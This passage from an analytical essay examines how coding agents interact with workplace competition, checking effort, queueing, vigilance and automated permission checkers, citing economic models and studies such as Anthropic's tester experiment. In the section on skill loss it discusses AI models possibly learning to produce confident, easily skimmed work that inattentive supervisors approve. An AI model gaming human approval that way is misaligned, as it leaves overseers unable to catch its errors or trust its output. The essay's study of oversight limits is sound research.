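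But experts got more out of each prompt. An expert's prompt led to about twelve actions, compared with five for a novice's, and produced five times as much text. Anthropic's comparison of success rates holds task value fixed, so it leaves out any advantage experts gain by taking on more valuable work or running more sessions. It also excludes sessions that run without a user present, where one person's reach might be greatest.

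Part of the gap between novices and other users may come from how Anthropic measured it. The model rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify, and verified success depends partly on tests passing, so a user who asks for tests is more likely to score well on both expertise and success. But novices also did worse on a looser measure, achieving at least partial success 77% of the time, compared with 91–92% for other users.

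The evidence does not establish that agents have reversed the earlier findings. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review from August, still interprets the evidence as showing the largest gains among inexperienced developers and on new projects. It also notes that no study it covers compares different generations of AI while holding experience and task difficulty constant. Without such a comparison, it's hard to tell whether agents changed who benefits or whether researchers studied different people doing different tasks.

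The research group Epoch AI looked at output instead. It used three AI models to estimate how many hours an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each change merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository. It then added up those hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked.

| Quarter | Days worked, all contributors | Days with 12 or more estimated hours | Days with 24 or more estimated hours |
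|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The rise since late 2025 is large, and no one could do 24 hours of unassisted work in a day. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something simpler. On a typical change, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

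These figures pool everyone's days, so they can't show whether a few people account for most of them. The 8.2% in the last quarter comes to about 69 days. Those could be one or two days from each of the 41 engineers, which would mean agents had made everyone faster, or 23 days from each of three engineers, which would mean a few had moved far ahead of the rest. The repository is public, so someone could check by calculating each contributor's share of the hours.

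### Pay, hiring and market share

If AI were concentrating rewards at the top, the effect should appear in pay, and so far there's little sign of it. Hidalgo-Pérez cites Humlum and Vestergaard, who found effects on wages very close to zero in administrative records, though their data come from the chatbot era. He also cites Lichtinger and Maasoum on stagnating demand for junior workers. Weak hiring of juniors makes it harder to get a job, but it doesn't show that people who already have one are earning more.

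Freelancers offer a more direct test, because clients can compare them and pay the best ones more. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes what Hui, Reshef and Zhou found after the release of ChatGPT and the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. Freelancers in exposed occupations lost both work and income. A strong record didn't protect them, apparently because clients found AI a good enough substitute for even the best freelancers. Some top freelancers seem to have been hit harder than the rest, which is roughly the opposite of a superstar effect.

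Differences between occupations could still grow. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) finds that better-paid occupations adopt agents more, although how well current tools suit the work explains more of the variation in adoption than pay and education combined. But a wider gap between programmers and cooks would not change how programmers compete with each other. Very high salaries for a few AI researchers would not settle whether AI concentrates rewards at the top either, since companies may be paying for the rare ability to build these systems and not for what agents let one employee produce.

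The case is stronger for firms. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) used US census data going back to 1982 and found sales concentrating in fewer firms across most industries. The share of American employees working for firms with more than 5,000 staff rose from 28% in 1987 to 34% in 2016. Concentration rose most in industries where productivity grew fastest, and similar patterns appeared in other rich countries. One possible cause is software that is expensive to set up but cheap to extend, such as Walmart's supply-chain tracking systems, whose cost a smaller shop could hardly have justified.

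AI may continue the trend. Babina and colleagues found that American firms that invested more in AI grew faster, and that the gains went mainly to larger firms. But their data predate agents, and a small firm can now rent the same agents as a large one. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) leaves open whether agents will entrench those who are already ahead or help others catch up. If superstar firms do take more of the market, their employees may gain little. Autor and colleagues found that the share of income going to workers fell mainly because business shifted towards firms that spend a smaller share of what they earn on wages.

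### Larger prizes or a greater fear of losing one's place

Much of the evidence that does suggest higher stakes is about people losing work, which can also widen the gap between winning and losing. Suppose the promotion is worth $20,000 more than Ruth's present job, and AI then makes it likely that whoever misses it will end up in a job paying $20,000 less than the present one. The gap is now $40,000, and in Lazear and Rosen's model one extra task becomes worth about $2,260 to her instead of $1,130, the same as if the company had doubled the prize.

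With more rivals, it matters whether rewards change at the top or the bottom, because a big prize for first place encourages gambling, while a penalty for last place can encourage care. But people who fear being dropped for completing too few tasks will check less. Hidalgo-Pérez's vulnerable workers are in that position, since they have to meet output quotas and so use AI heavily and paste in its output without validating it.

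The effect on wages and entry may also depend on which tasks AI takes over. According to research discussed in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), automating the expert parts of a job opens it to more workers and lowers its wages, while automating the inexpert parts does the reverse. Even without a superstar effect, if agents take over routine coding and leave the design work to people, programming jobs may become fewer and better paid, and losing one would hurt more.

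The premise that AI concentrates rewards at the top is plausible but poorly supported for individual workers. Use of agents is very uneven, and beginners get less out of them, but the best direct comparison finds little difference between competent users and experts, and the evidence from freelancers points the other way. The evidence for firms is stronger, though most of it predates the technology. The alternative link in the original chain, that AI reduces what people must give up to work faster, is better supported. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with it, although they don't show how much extra output an engineer gets by giving up an hour of checking.

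The wider argument doesn't depend on superstar rewards. A rat race needs only rewards that depend on rank, and even a modest promotion is enough. The race could even become more intense if AI narrows differences in skill. Suppose Ruth's greater skill used to put her ten tasks ahead of Daniel on average, and luck still has a standard deviation of five tasks for each of them. An extra task would then have been worth only about $415 to her, because she would probably have won without it. If AI brings Daniel up to her level, an extra task is worth $1,130 to her, and so is the time she would have spent reading, since she could use it to do that task.

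## When a worker gains by delegating without checking

Workers can gain by skipping checks even when they have no rivals, so measuring the effect of competition requires knowing what a worker would do without them.

### A worker with no rivals

Huang and colleagues model a worker who receives one task and makes two choices. The worker chooses d, the probability of delegating the task to AI, and s, the effort spent checking what the AI did, on a scale from 0 to 1. A worker who finds an error does the task again by hand. The task then succeeds with probability

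p = (1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w,

where p_w is the worker's own success rate, p_a is the AI's, and φ(s) is the chance that checking with effort s catches an error. The three terms cover a worker who succeeds by hand, an AI that succeeds alone, and an AI that fails but has its mistake caught and fixed.

The worker's expected cost is

(1 − d)C_w + d[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w].

C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, C_a is the cost of running the AI, and C_v(s) is the cost of checking. A worker who catches an error also has to do the task again.

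In the paper's default example, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. The employer also subtracts only 30% of the worker's effort from its own payoff. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI 65% of the time, but the AI costs nothing to run. Checking with effort s lowers the worker's payoff by s and catches an error with probability 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is the worker's checking ability. Doing the task by hand lowers the worker's payoff by 5 × (1 − β), where β is the worker's efficiency, so the reduction is 2.5 if β is 0.5.

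| What the worker does (efficiency 0.5) | Checking effort | Chance of success | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | – | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegates without checking | 0 | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks, ability 0.3 | 0.49 | 71% | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Delegates and checks, ability 1 | 0.68 | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

This worker always delegates, because even unchecked delegation yields 3.1, while working by hand yields 2.0. The worker checks only if their checking ability is above about 0.18. Below that, they check nothing and the employer gets 4.9, less than the 6.75 it would have had without buying the AI. Workers with abilities between 0.18 and about 0.37 check, but they catch too few errors for the employer to gain from the AI. Both sides are better off only when the worker's ability is above 0.37.

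Even the best checker in the table checks too little by the standard of someone who had the employer's stakes and also bore the full burden of the effort. That person would check as hard as the model allows (s = 1) at an ability of 0.3 or 1, and would do the task by hand at an ability of 0.1. The worker chooses differently because success is worth less to the worker than to the employer.

Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the pattern visible, and it is no longer safe to assume that the AI is less reliable than the worker. If the AI succeeds 90% of the time, unchecked delegation is worth 6.6 to the worker and 11.4 to the employer, much more than manual work is worth to either. A worker with a checking ability of 0.5 still checks nothing, while someone with the employer's stakes would check a little (s = 0.30). But the employer now loses only about 0.35 from the missing check,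 or 3% of what it could have had. In this example, better AI reduces the loss per task from over-delegation, even though it also raises the pay needed to keep workers checking. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that pay based only on accuracy would have to grow without limit to keep people checking as AI errors become rare.

### Why behaviour jumps

In this model, small changes in a worker's abilities can cause large changes in behaviour. For any given checking effort, the worker's payoff is a straight line in d. For example, delegating half the time without checking gives a payoff of 2.55, halfway between 2.0 and 3.1. If delegating a little is worthwhile, delegating everything is better, so the worker delegates either everything or nothing.

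A worker who is poor at checking and has an efficiency of 0.72 gets a payoff of 3.1 from either working by hand or delegating without checking, and so is indifferent between them. A slightly less efficient worker delegates everything, and the employer's payoff drops from about 7.1 to 4.9. The worker's own payoff hardly changes, so if the employer asked, staff might say that AI had made little difference to them.

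Becoming a better checker can also make a worker less valuable to the employer. With an efficiency of 0.8 and a checking ability of 0.35, the worker does everything by hand and the employer gets 7.2. If checking ability rises to 0.36, the worker delegates everything and checks with an effort of 0.76, and the employer gets 7.05. The worker saves some effort but still misses about two-thirds of the AI's errors.

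Better AI can have the same effect, even if efficiency stays at 0.8, when the worker is too poor at checking to bother. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the worker switches from working by hand to delegating, because delegating now pays 3.8 and working by hand pays 3.5. The employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2. If the worker wrongly believes the AI has improved, the employer gets 4.9 and the worker gets 3.1, less than the 3.5 from working by hand. A log of what the worker delegated would look the same whether the worker was mistaken about the AI or rationally cutting corners.

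The jump is between working by hand and delegating. For a worker who already delegates, checking effort rises smoothly from zero as ability passes 0.18. Huang and colleagues show that checking effort can also jump if a quick skim finds almost nothing, because checking a little is then pointless. They also add a small penalty that rises with the square of d, to represent the difficulty of fitting AI into part of a job. With this penalty, some workers delegate part of the time, but the harmful cases remain.

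The paper offers little information about how common those cases are. As an illustration, Huang and colleagues fitted the model to data from one clinician reading chest X-rays, counting a case as a success only if all 14 findings matched the experts' labels. The clinician succeeded in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with AI, while the AI alone succeeded in 36.8%. From this they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. But with only 38 cases, the difference between the AI alone and the clinician with AI is a single X-ray. They had also removed cases in which the clinician seemed to overrule a correct AI. They present the exercise as a way to connect data to the model, not as a test of the model.

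### Accepting less is different from checking more

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) gets the same basic result from a simpler model, in which a person sees an AI's answer and either accepts it or works out an answer alone. Suppose a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and the effort of working it out is equivalent to losing 2. Being right rather than wrong is worth 20 points, so the effort is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 2/20, or ten percentage points. Someone who would be right 90% of the time alone will therefore accept the answer of an AI that is right 82% of the time.

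Holstein and colleagues tested this on 180 people who had five minutes to classify 30 distorted images. One group earned a fixed amount for each right answer and accepted the AI's suggestion on 50.5% of images. A second group earned less per right answer but got a bonus for right answers they had worked out themselves, and accepted it on 13.0% of images. A third group could earn the bonus only on images where the AI was unsure, and accepted it on 19.9%.

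Accuracy was nearly the same in all three groups, at 64.3% in the first, 63.2% in the second and 65.3% in the third. This is partly because some people in the second group chose to solve an image themselves but then gave the AI's answer to collect the bonus. On images they chose to solve themselves, people in the second group matched the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the first group. Some of those matches must be honest agreement, but several participants said they were after the bonus.

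The experiment supports the claim that people accept AI answers partly to avoid effort. It also shows how acceptance rates could mislead an employer, who might see acceptance fall from 50.5% to 13.0% and conclude that oversight had greatly improved, even though slightly fewer answers were right. The task was quite unlike supervising an agent, though, because people either took the AI's answer or started from scratch, and they couldn't inspect how the AI had reached it.

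### Adding a rival

Neither model includes a second worker. The simple model below, invented for illustration, adds one and combines the contest between Ruth and Daniel with the harm from unchecked errors.

Each of them has a fixed amount of time and spends a share v of it on checking. The rest goes on production, so output is k(1 − v) plus luck. Errors that slip through do expected harm of L·exp(−av), which means that the first hour of checking prevents more harm than the second. Each worker bears a share λ of the harm from their own errors. Whoever produces more wins a promotion, and W is the prize gap. Leaving out the pay he gets either way, Daniel's expected payoff is

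W × G(k(v_Ruth − v_Daniel)) − λL·exp(−a·v_Daniel),

where G is the distribution of luck from Lazear and Rosen's model.

If Daniel moves a little time from checking to production, he improves his chance of promotion but bears more harm. He stops when the two balance. Ruth faces the same choice, so they end up level, and

W·g(0)·k = λ·L·a·exp(−av).

As before, W·g(0) is what one more unit of output is worth to either of them when they are level.

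Suppose k is 40, L is 100 and a is 4, and the firm values each unit of output at 1. The firm wants to maximise 40(1 − v) − 100·exp(−4v), so it would like each worker to spend 58% of the time checking. Suppose also that workers bear half the harm they cause (λ = 0.5).

| Value to the worker of one more unit, W·g(0) | Share of time spent checking | Output | Expected harm | Output minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
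| What the firm wants | 0.58 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 31 | 40 | −9 |
| 5 | 0 | 40 | 100 | −60 |

Ruth and Daniel each have an even chance of promotion in every row. The middle prize creates another rat race, in which each produces nearly twice as much as the firm would like and bears harm of 20 instead of 5, without becoming more likely to win.

Over-delegation starts here when W·g(0) is greater than λ, so that the worker's share of the value of output, received through the contest, is larger than their share of the harm. Bearing only half the harm isn't enough by itself. If W·g(0) were 0.5, the worker would get half the value of each unit and bear half the harm, and would check exactly as much as the firm wants. The exponential curve and the particular numbers affect how much people check, but they don't change the point at which over-delegation starts.

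The line is easy to cross. With the same $20,000 promotion, if luck has a standard deviation of ten tasks and each task is worth $500 to the firm, one more task is worth about $560 to Daniel, so W·g(0) is about 1.13. He spends 37% of his time checking. If his errors usually surface after he has changed teams, λ may be close to zero, and then almost any prize will make him check too little.

### What the rivalry model assumes

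The result holds only if luck matters enough. If it matters very little, a worker who expects a close contest may do better by dropping out. With a standard deviation of five units, the smallest prize in the table is worth about 18. An even chance of winning it is worth 9, which is less than the 10 in harm that each worker bears. Daniel would rather give up on the promotion and check all day, but then Ruth could win with less effort, so the equilibrium no longer holds. With a standard deviation of ten, the three prizes are worth about 35, 71 and 177, and neither worker wants to drop out.

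*Nice guys don't always finish last* (2020) traces this restriction through the literature from Lazear and Rosen onwards, and *The psychology of prizes* (2024) makes similar assumptions about the spread of luck and the curvature of effort costs. Contests with little luck may still produce careless work, but we can't use the formula above to calculate how much.

The model also assumes that the rivals are equally able. If Ruth starts ten units ahead and luck has a standard deviation of ten, one more unit is less likely to change the result for either rival. With the middle prize, both then spend 29% of their time checking instead of 23%. The figures for equal rivals are therefore closer to a worst case than to what happens in a typical office.

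The model assumes fixed working time, but workers in it wouldn't check more even if a bigger prize made them work longer. Each extra hour of launching tasks is worth as much as the last, so they would spend all the added time launching tasks. Checking would get more time only if production had diminishing returns, as routine work does in Qiu, Yu and Xu's *Performance Manipulation* (2026), another version of their paper on benchmark hacking.

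In a version of their model without rivals, better AI still increases the share of people who do only routine work. With rivals, better AI could raise or lower that share. Routine work becomes more productive, but everyone also aims for a higher score, and some people can reach it only by adding creative work. So even a model designed to isolate competition doesn't predict that AI and rivalry always worsen each other's effects.

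### When errors count against the score

So far, the contest has ignored errors. Suppose instead that each error counts against the worker's score with probability δ before the firm decides on the promotion. On average, the score is then k(1 − v) − δL·exp(−av), and the balance becomes

W·g(0)·[k − δLa·exp(−av)] = λLa·exp(−av).

The bracket is what Daniel's score gains when he gives up some checking. It used to be k, but he now has to subtract the errors that the firm will notice in time. (The calculation uses the average penalty and ignores the extra luck involved in whether a particular error turns up.) With the same numbers as before, each worker spends the following share of time checking:

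| Chance that an error counts in time, δ | W·g(0) = 1 | W·g(0) = 2 | W·g(0) = 5 | Very large prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

When the prize is very large, workers ignore the harm they bear themselves, because it is tiny next to the promotion, and do whatever maximises their score. If every error counts, the score matches what the firm wants, and they spend 58% of their time checking, however strong the competition. If only one error in ten counts, they don't check at all. So checking depends mainly on whether errors enter the ranking before the firm awards the prize.

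In general, workers check too little when (1 − δ) × W·g(0) is greater than λ. This can't happen when δ is 1. In that case, workers check slightly too much when the prize is modest, because each error counts against them twice, once in the ranking and once directly.

δ depends partly on timing. Suppose half the bugs in any piece of work surface within three months, half of the remainder in the next three, and so on. If the firm decides on promotions every quarter and people work at a steady pace, only about 28% of the quarter's bugs will have surfaced by the decision, since much of the work is only weeks old. With an annual decision, about 66% of the year's bugs will have surfaced. For a very large prize, switching from quarterly to annual decisions raises the share of time spent checking from 0.26 to 0.47, with the same prize and equally good agents.

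The firm also has to know who was responsible for each bug. If it traces only half of the bugs to the right person, the annual figure falls from 66% to 33%, and checking falls to 0.30. An agent's mistake in shared code may be especially hard to trace when several people's agents have since edited the same file.

Errors can even help the person who made them. Suppose Ruth has to repair Daniel's bugs, which leaves her less time for her own work. If a fifth of the harm he causes comes off her score and none comes off his, his carelessness helps him in the ranking. With the smallest prize in the table, both then spend 27% of their time checking instead of 40%.

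A firm can also change what the prize depends on. In *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments*, Curry and Mongrain (2009) study how to arrange prizes so that an organiser can deter cheating with less monitoring. They point out that the gain from cheating depends on whether rivals cheat too, so the same rules can support more than one stable outcome. Giving first prize to whoever did best without cheating reduces this problem. For Ruth and Daniel, that would mean promoting whoever has the best record once someone has examined the work. This rule is harder to apply when the harm comes from honest errors, because even a careful worker's code has some bugs.

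If errors count in time to affect a contest, competition can make people more careful than they would be without a rival. Suppose Daniel has no rival, earns a bonus of 1 for each unit he produces, and bears only a tenth of the harm from his errors. He doesn't check at all. If he then enters a promotion contest in which every error counts, with W·g(0) equal to 2 and the same bonus and share of the harm, he spends 49% of his time checking, because unread code could now lose him the promotion.

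## How much agent work a person can supervise

A promotion rule that counts errors may make Daniel want to read more of his agents' code, but his time to read it is limited. If agents produce more than their supervisors have time to check, no promotion rule or pay scheme will enable them to check all of it.

### How many agents one person can run

Researchers who study robots ran into this problem more than twenty years ago. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. For agents, the formula is

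fan-out = 1 + (time an agent can run alone) / (time each check takes),

where a check includes giving the agent its next instruction. Suppose an agent can run alone for 20 minutes and a check takes five. While one agent runs, its supervisor has time to check four others, so she can run five altogether.

If better agents can run alone for 45 minutes but leave more to read, so that each check takes 15 minutes, the fan-out falls to four. To keep five agents going, she would have to check 45 minutes of work in about 11 minutes. Longer runs add capacity only if checking time grows more slowly than running time. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that is instructed in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could use up all the time saved.

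Ruth spends an hour setting each task and reading the result, so extra agents help her little. If an agent finishes each task in 20 minutes, her fan-out, the number of agents she can keep busy, is 1.3. To keep twelve busy, she would need tasks that take an agent eleven hours but still take only one hour of her time.

Fan-out also depends on how good the work has to be. An operator can leave a robot alone until its performance drops below an acceptable level, and Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) point out in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that raising this level shortens the time alone. Lowering the standard therefore raises fan-out, and so does skimping on checks. With agents that run for 20 minutes, Daniel can raise his fan-out from 5 to 21 by checking for one minute instead of five. A manager who counts only running agents would mistake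 this for a fourfold improvement, even though each agent's work is checked less.

Even for identical robots that don't affect each other's work, the formula gives only an upper limit. An operator who returns to a robot needs time to work out what it has been doing, and the robot's performance may keep falling meanwhile. If this adds two minutes to a five-minute check, the fan-out drops from 5 to just under 4.

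Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, simulated one operator controlling several drones. The predicted number of drones the operator could control fell by up to 67% when the model included the time drones spend waiting for attention, mostly because operators lose track of the situation. It still fell by 36% in a highly automated system where the operator handled only exceptions, which is roughly how people use agents that run for hours.

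The number of agents a person can supervise probably varies by task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study by Olsen and Wood in which the gains from adding robots levelled off at about eight, but it also reports tasks with no plateau. Better software can help. In a controlled study of 16 people, *ParallelPilot* (2026), an interface for tracking coding agents, helped participants run more agents at once and finish more work with less tracking effort. But some felt less familiar with the code afterwards, and participants did not always know how to steer an agent even when they knew it needed help.

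### Why reviews back up before the reviewer runs out of time

The fan-out formula assumes that agents need attention one at a time, at convenient intervals, but three may finish while their supervisor is reading a fourth's work. Suppose Ruth now reviews code for her whole team and can clear ten items a day on average. In the simplest standard model of a queue, items arrive at random and vary in how long they take to read.

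| Items arriving per day | Share of Ruth's time in use | Average delay, including reading | Average number of items waiting or being read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | Half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |
| More than 10 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

When eight items arrive a day, Ruth has nothing to read for a fifth of her time, yet the average item takes half a day from arrival to the end of her review. This is because she can't use spare time on a quiet Monday to read items that won't arrive until a busy Thursday. As arrivals approach ten a day, she has too little spare time to clear the backlog from busy days, and above ten she never catches up.

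The delay gives her a strong reason to skim. At 9.5 items a day, spending 20% less time on each would cut the average delay from two days to a third of a day. Her colleagues would notice the faster reviews at once but might take months to find the extra bugs.

In a shared queue, one worker's haste can also slow down everyone else. If Daniel adds a ninth item to the usual eight, his item takes a day to get through and delays each of the others by half a day, or four days in total. His colleagues bear four-fifths of the extra delay, which could even help him if they are competing for promotion.

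*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a reviewer who weighs the damage from a missed error against the delay that reading a draft causes to everything else in the queue. In one example, she starts by reading any draft with more than an 11% chance of containing an error. Then risky drafts become more common, the queue gets busier, and she raises the threshold to 33%, so drafts with a risk between 11% and 33% now go through unread.

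This reviewer takes everyone's delays into account, and with that much work arriving, she is right to check less. So an overloaded reviewer who checks lightly isn't necessarily over-delegating. The fault may lie with the people who send her too much work because the resulting delays fall on others.

Errors she misses make the queue longer, because they come back as repairs. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour to review, but 15% of drafts come back and need an average of 2 hours 20 minutes of further work. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, so the team can handle only about 18% more tasks, even though AI drafting takes almost no time. If one task arrives every two hours, the average wait before anyone starts on it is 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes without, because the occasional long repair delays everything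 behind it. AI shortens the wait only when about three or more tasks arrive every four hours.

### Watching for errors that rarely happen

A supervisor with enough time may still miss errors because her attention fades. During the Second World War, radar operators got worse at spotting signals the longer they watched, and Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in the laboratory. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. According to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, the decline in Mackworth's two-hour task was most prominent after 30 minutes, but later studies found that it could begin within five minutes.

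People may detect less because they become worse at telling a target from everything else, or because they become more reluctant to report one. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces attempts to separate these explanations back to the early 1960s. The difference could matter to employers, since a bonus for reporting problems might overcome reluctance but do little for someone who can no longer spot them. The decline is well established, but Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) say in *Advances in vigilance research* that psychologists still disagree about its cause.

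Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) applied this research to factories and aircraft. Engineers automated a process because the machine did it better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that the machine was doing it properly. Nobody can watch for rare faults for much more than half an hour, so the job needs an automatic alarm. But then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

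Operators also lose skills they don't practise, and when they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong and the job is harder than normal. They need time to understand the situation, too. Bainbridge mentions operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking manual control to get a feel for what the plant was doing. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation would lack their skills.

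Reviewing code differs in some ways from the monitoring tasks studied in vigilance research. A pull request can wait a few hours, unlike an aircraft emergency, and reading code is more active than watching a dial. The research therefore applies best to people who watch agents run or approve a long series of nearly identical requests.

### The price of keeping people alert

As an AI's errors become rarer, an employer has to pay people more to keep looking for them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at the Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

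Suppose a proper check always catches an error, and Daniel would want at least $10 for the effort of doing one. The company can't see whether he checked, so it pays him for each correct result. If the AI gets one result in ten wrong, checking raises his chance of being paid by ten percentage points, so he'll do it only if a correct result earns him at least $100. If the AI gets one in a hundred wrong, a correct result has to earn him at least $1,000.

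Checking could still be well worth doing. If each error costs the company $2,000 and one result in 100 is wrong, spending $10 to check each result prevents $20 of damage on average. But the company would pay about $1,000 for each error Daniel catches, because it also pays him to check the 99 results that were right.

Yin and colleagues prove that when pay rises linearly with accuracy, the employer's cost of getting workers to check the AI's output grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. An employer who could tell some other way who had checked would not face this problem.

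Bastani and Cachon's research suggests that an employer might delay using the AI, rely on it completely and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Keeping people alert is less of a problem if the AI fails in predictable places, because they can then concentrate on those.

People seem to put in less effort when an AI's predictions sound confident. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found this in an online fact-checking experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They also found that participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. People can therefore check less without trusting the AI too much.

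### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. People who delegate do less of the work themselves, so they gradually lose the skills they need to judge it, and beginners may never acquire them. People who delegate also rely on shortcuts, as when experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

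The agents may then adapt to inattentive supervisors. If AI companies train their models by rewarding work that supervisors approve, the models may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This would make errors harder to catch even if the supervisors' skills stayed the same.

The evidence for skill loss is suggestive, but much of it comes from other settings. For instance, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on people writing essays with a chatbot, and developers' accounts of how tedious supervising agents is. Neither measures how much worse a programmer becomes at finding bugs after a year of delegating. Researchers could test this by planting the same bugs in the work of two groups of programmers, one of which regularly codes without AI, and comparing how many each group finds.

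Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and requires the user to follow a plan with many steps. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This seems right for at least one kind of adaptation, since a supervisor who has learned where one model tends to fail may have to learn again when the next is released. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools would help, but doubt that any interface can prevent fatigue over a long session or make up for missing expertise.

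If they are right about skill loss, competition would probably make it worse. Ruth could keep her skills by coding without agents one day a week, but she would give up a fifth of the time she could spend on measured output. The benefit might take years to appear, while the company may decide on promotions every quarter.

### A test of people against an automated checker

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to run a command but reject 39% of its plans. Users evidently still care what the agent does. Most permission prompts concern routine commands, and a developer may see hundreds of them in a day, while a plan contains decisions worth arguing about. The 39% doesn't measure how many errors users catch, though, because they also reject plans when they want something else.

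To find out whether people miss dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

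Anthropic also tested the same commands with auto mode, in which an automated checker blocks actions it classifies as too risky. The checker stopped 89% of the commands, while the testers stopped 13.6%.

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both the testers and the checker would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the checker alone. The testers stopped only 5% of the commands the checker missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

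The testers' detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's stayed flat. The testers' decline fits the research on vigilance. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different testers, who may have differed in other ways. The testers may also have missed more because they had learned that the prompts were usually harmless, not because they were tired.

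The study's main weakness is that nobody was working on their own code. The testers had no customer database to lose, and may not have known which commands were unusual for the project. Developers would probably do better on their own systems, but even three times the testers' detection rate would be only 41%.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But Anthropic didn't assign users to modes at random, and people may use auto mode for different kinds of work. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing.

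These results are strong evidence that less human checking doesn't always mean worse supervision. If Daniel stops reading permission prompts and turns on a checker that catches far more than he did, he is supervising his agents better. Based on the study's numbers, he could run nearly eight times as many agents before the same number of dangerous commands got through. For some people the alternative to such a checker is no checking, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

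### What the checker leaves to people

Stopping an agent from deleting a database is a different job from deciding whether its code is right. When Anthropic first described auto mode, its checker didn't look at edits to files inside the project, partly because people could review those later. It would not have caught a function that calculated sales tax at the wrong rate. Someone would still have had to read the function or write a test that caught the mistake.

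Auto mode may even add to this work. Anthropic found that teams and businesses using it completed about 25% more pull requests, though this could be partly because busier developers are more likely to turn it on. If auto mode caused the increase and Ruth's team went from eight pull requests a day to ten, she would have no slack left, and her backlog would keep growing.

Developers also use automated checkers to review finished code. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) has models from different companies audit one another's work, because each has its own "biases and blindspots". Another runs separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, after finding that a single review of everything produces generic advice.

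A second checker adds less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each misses 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 20% still get through, even though the second check makes people more confident in the result.

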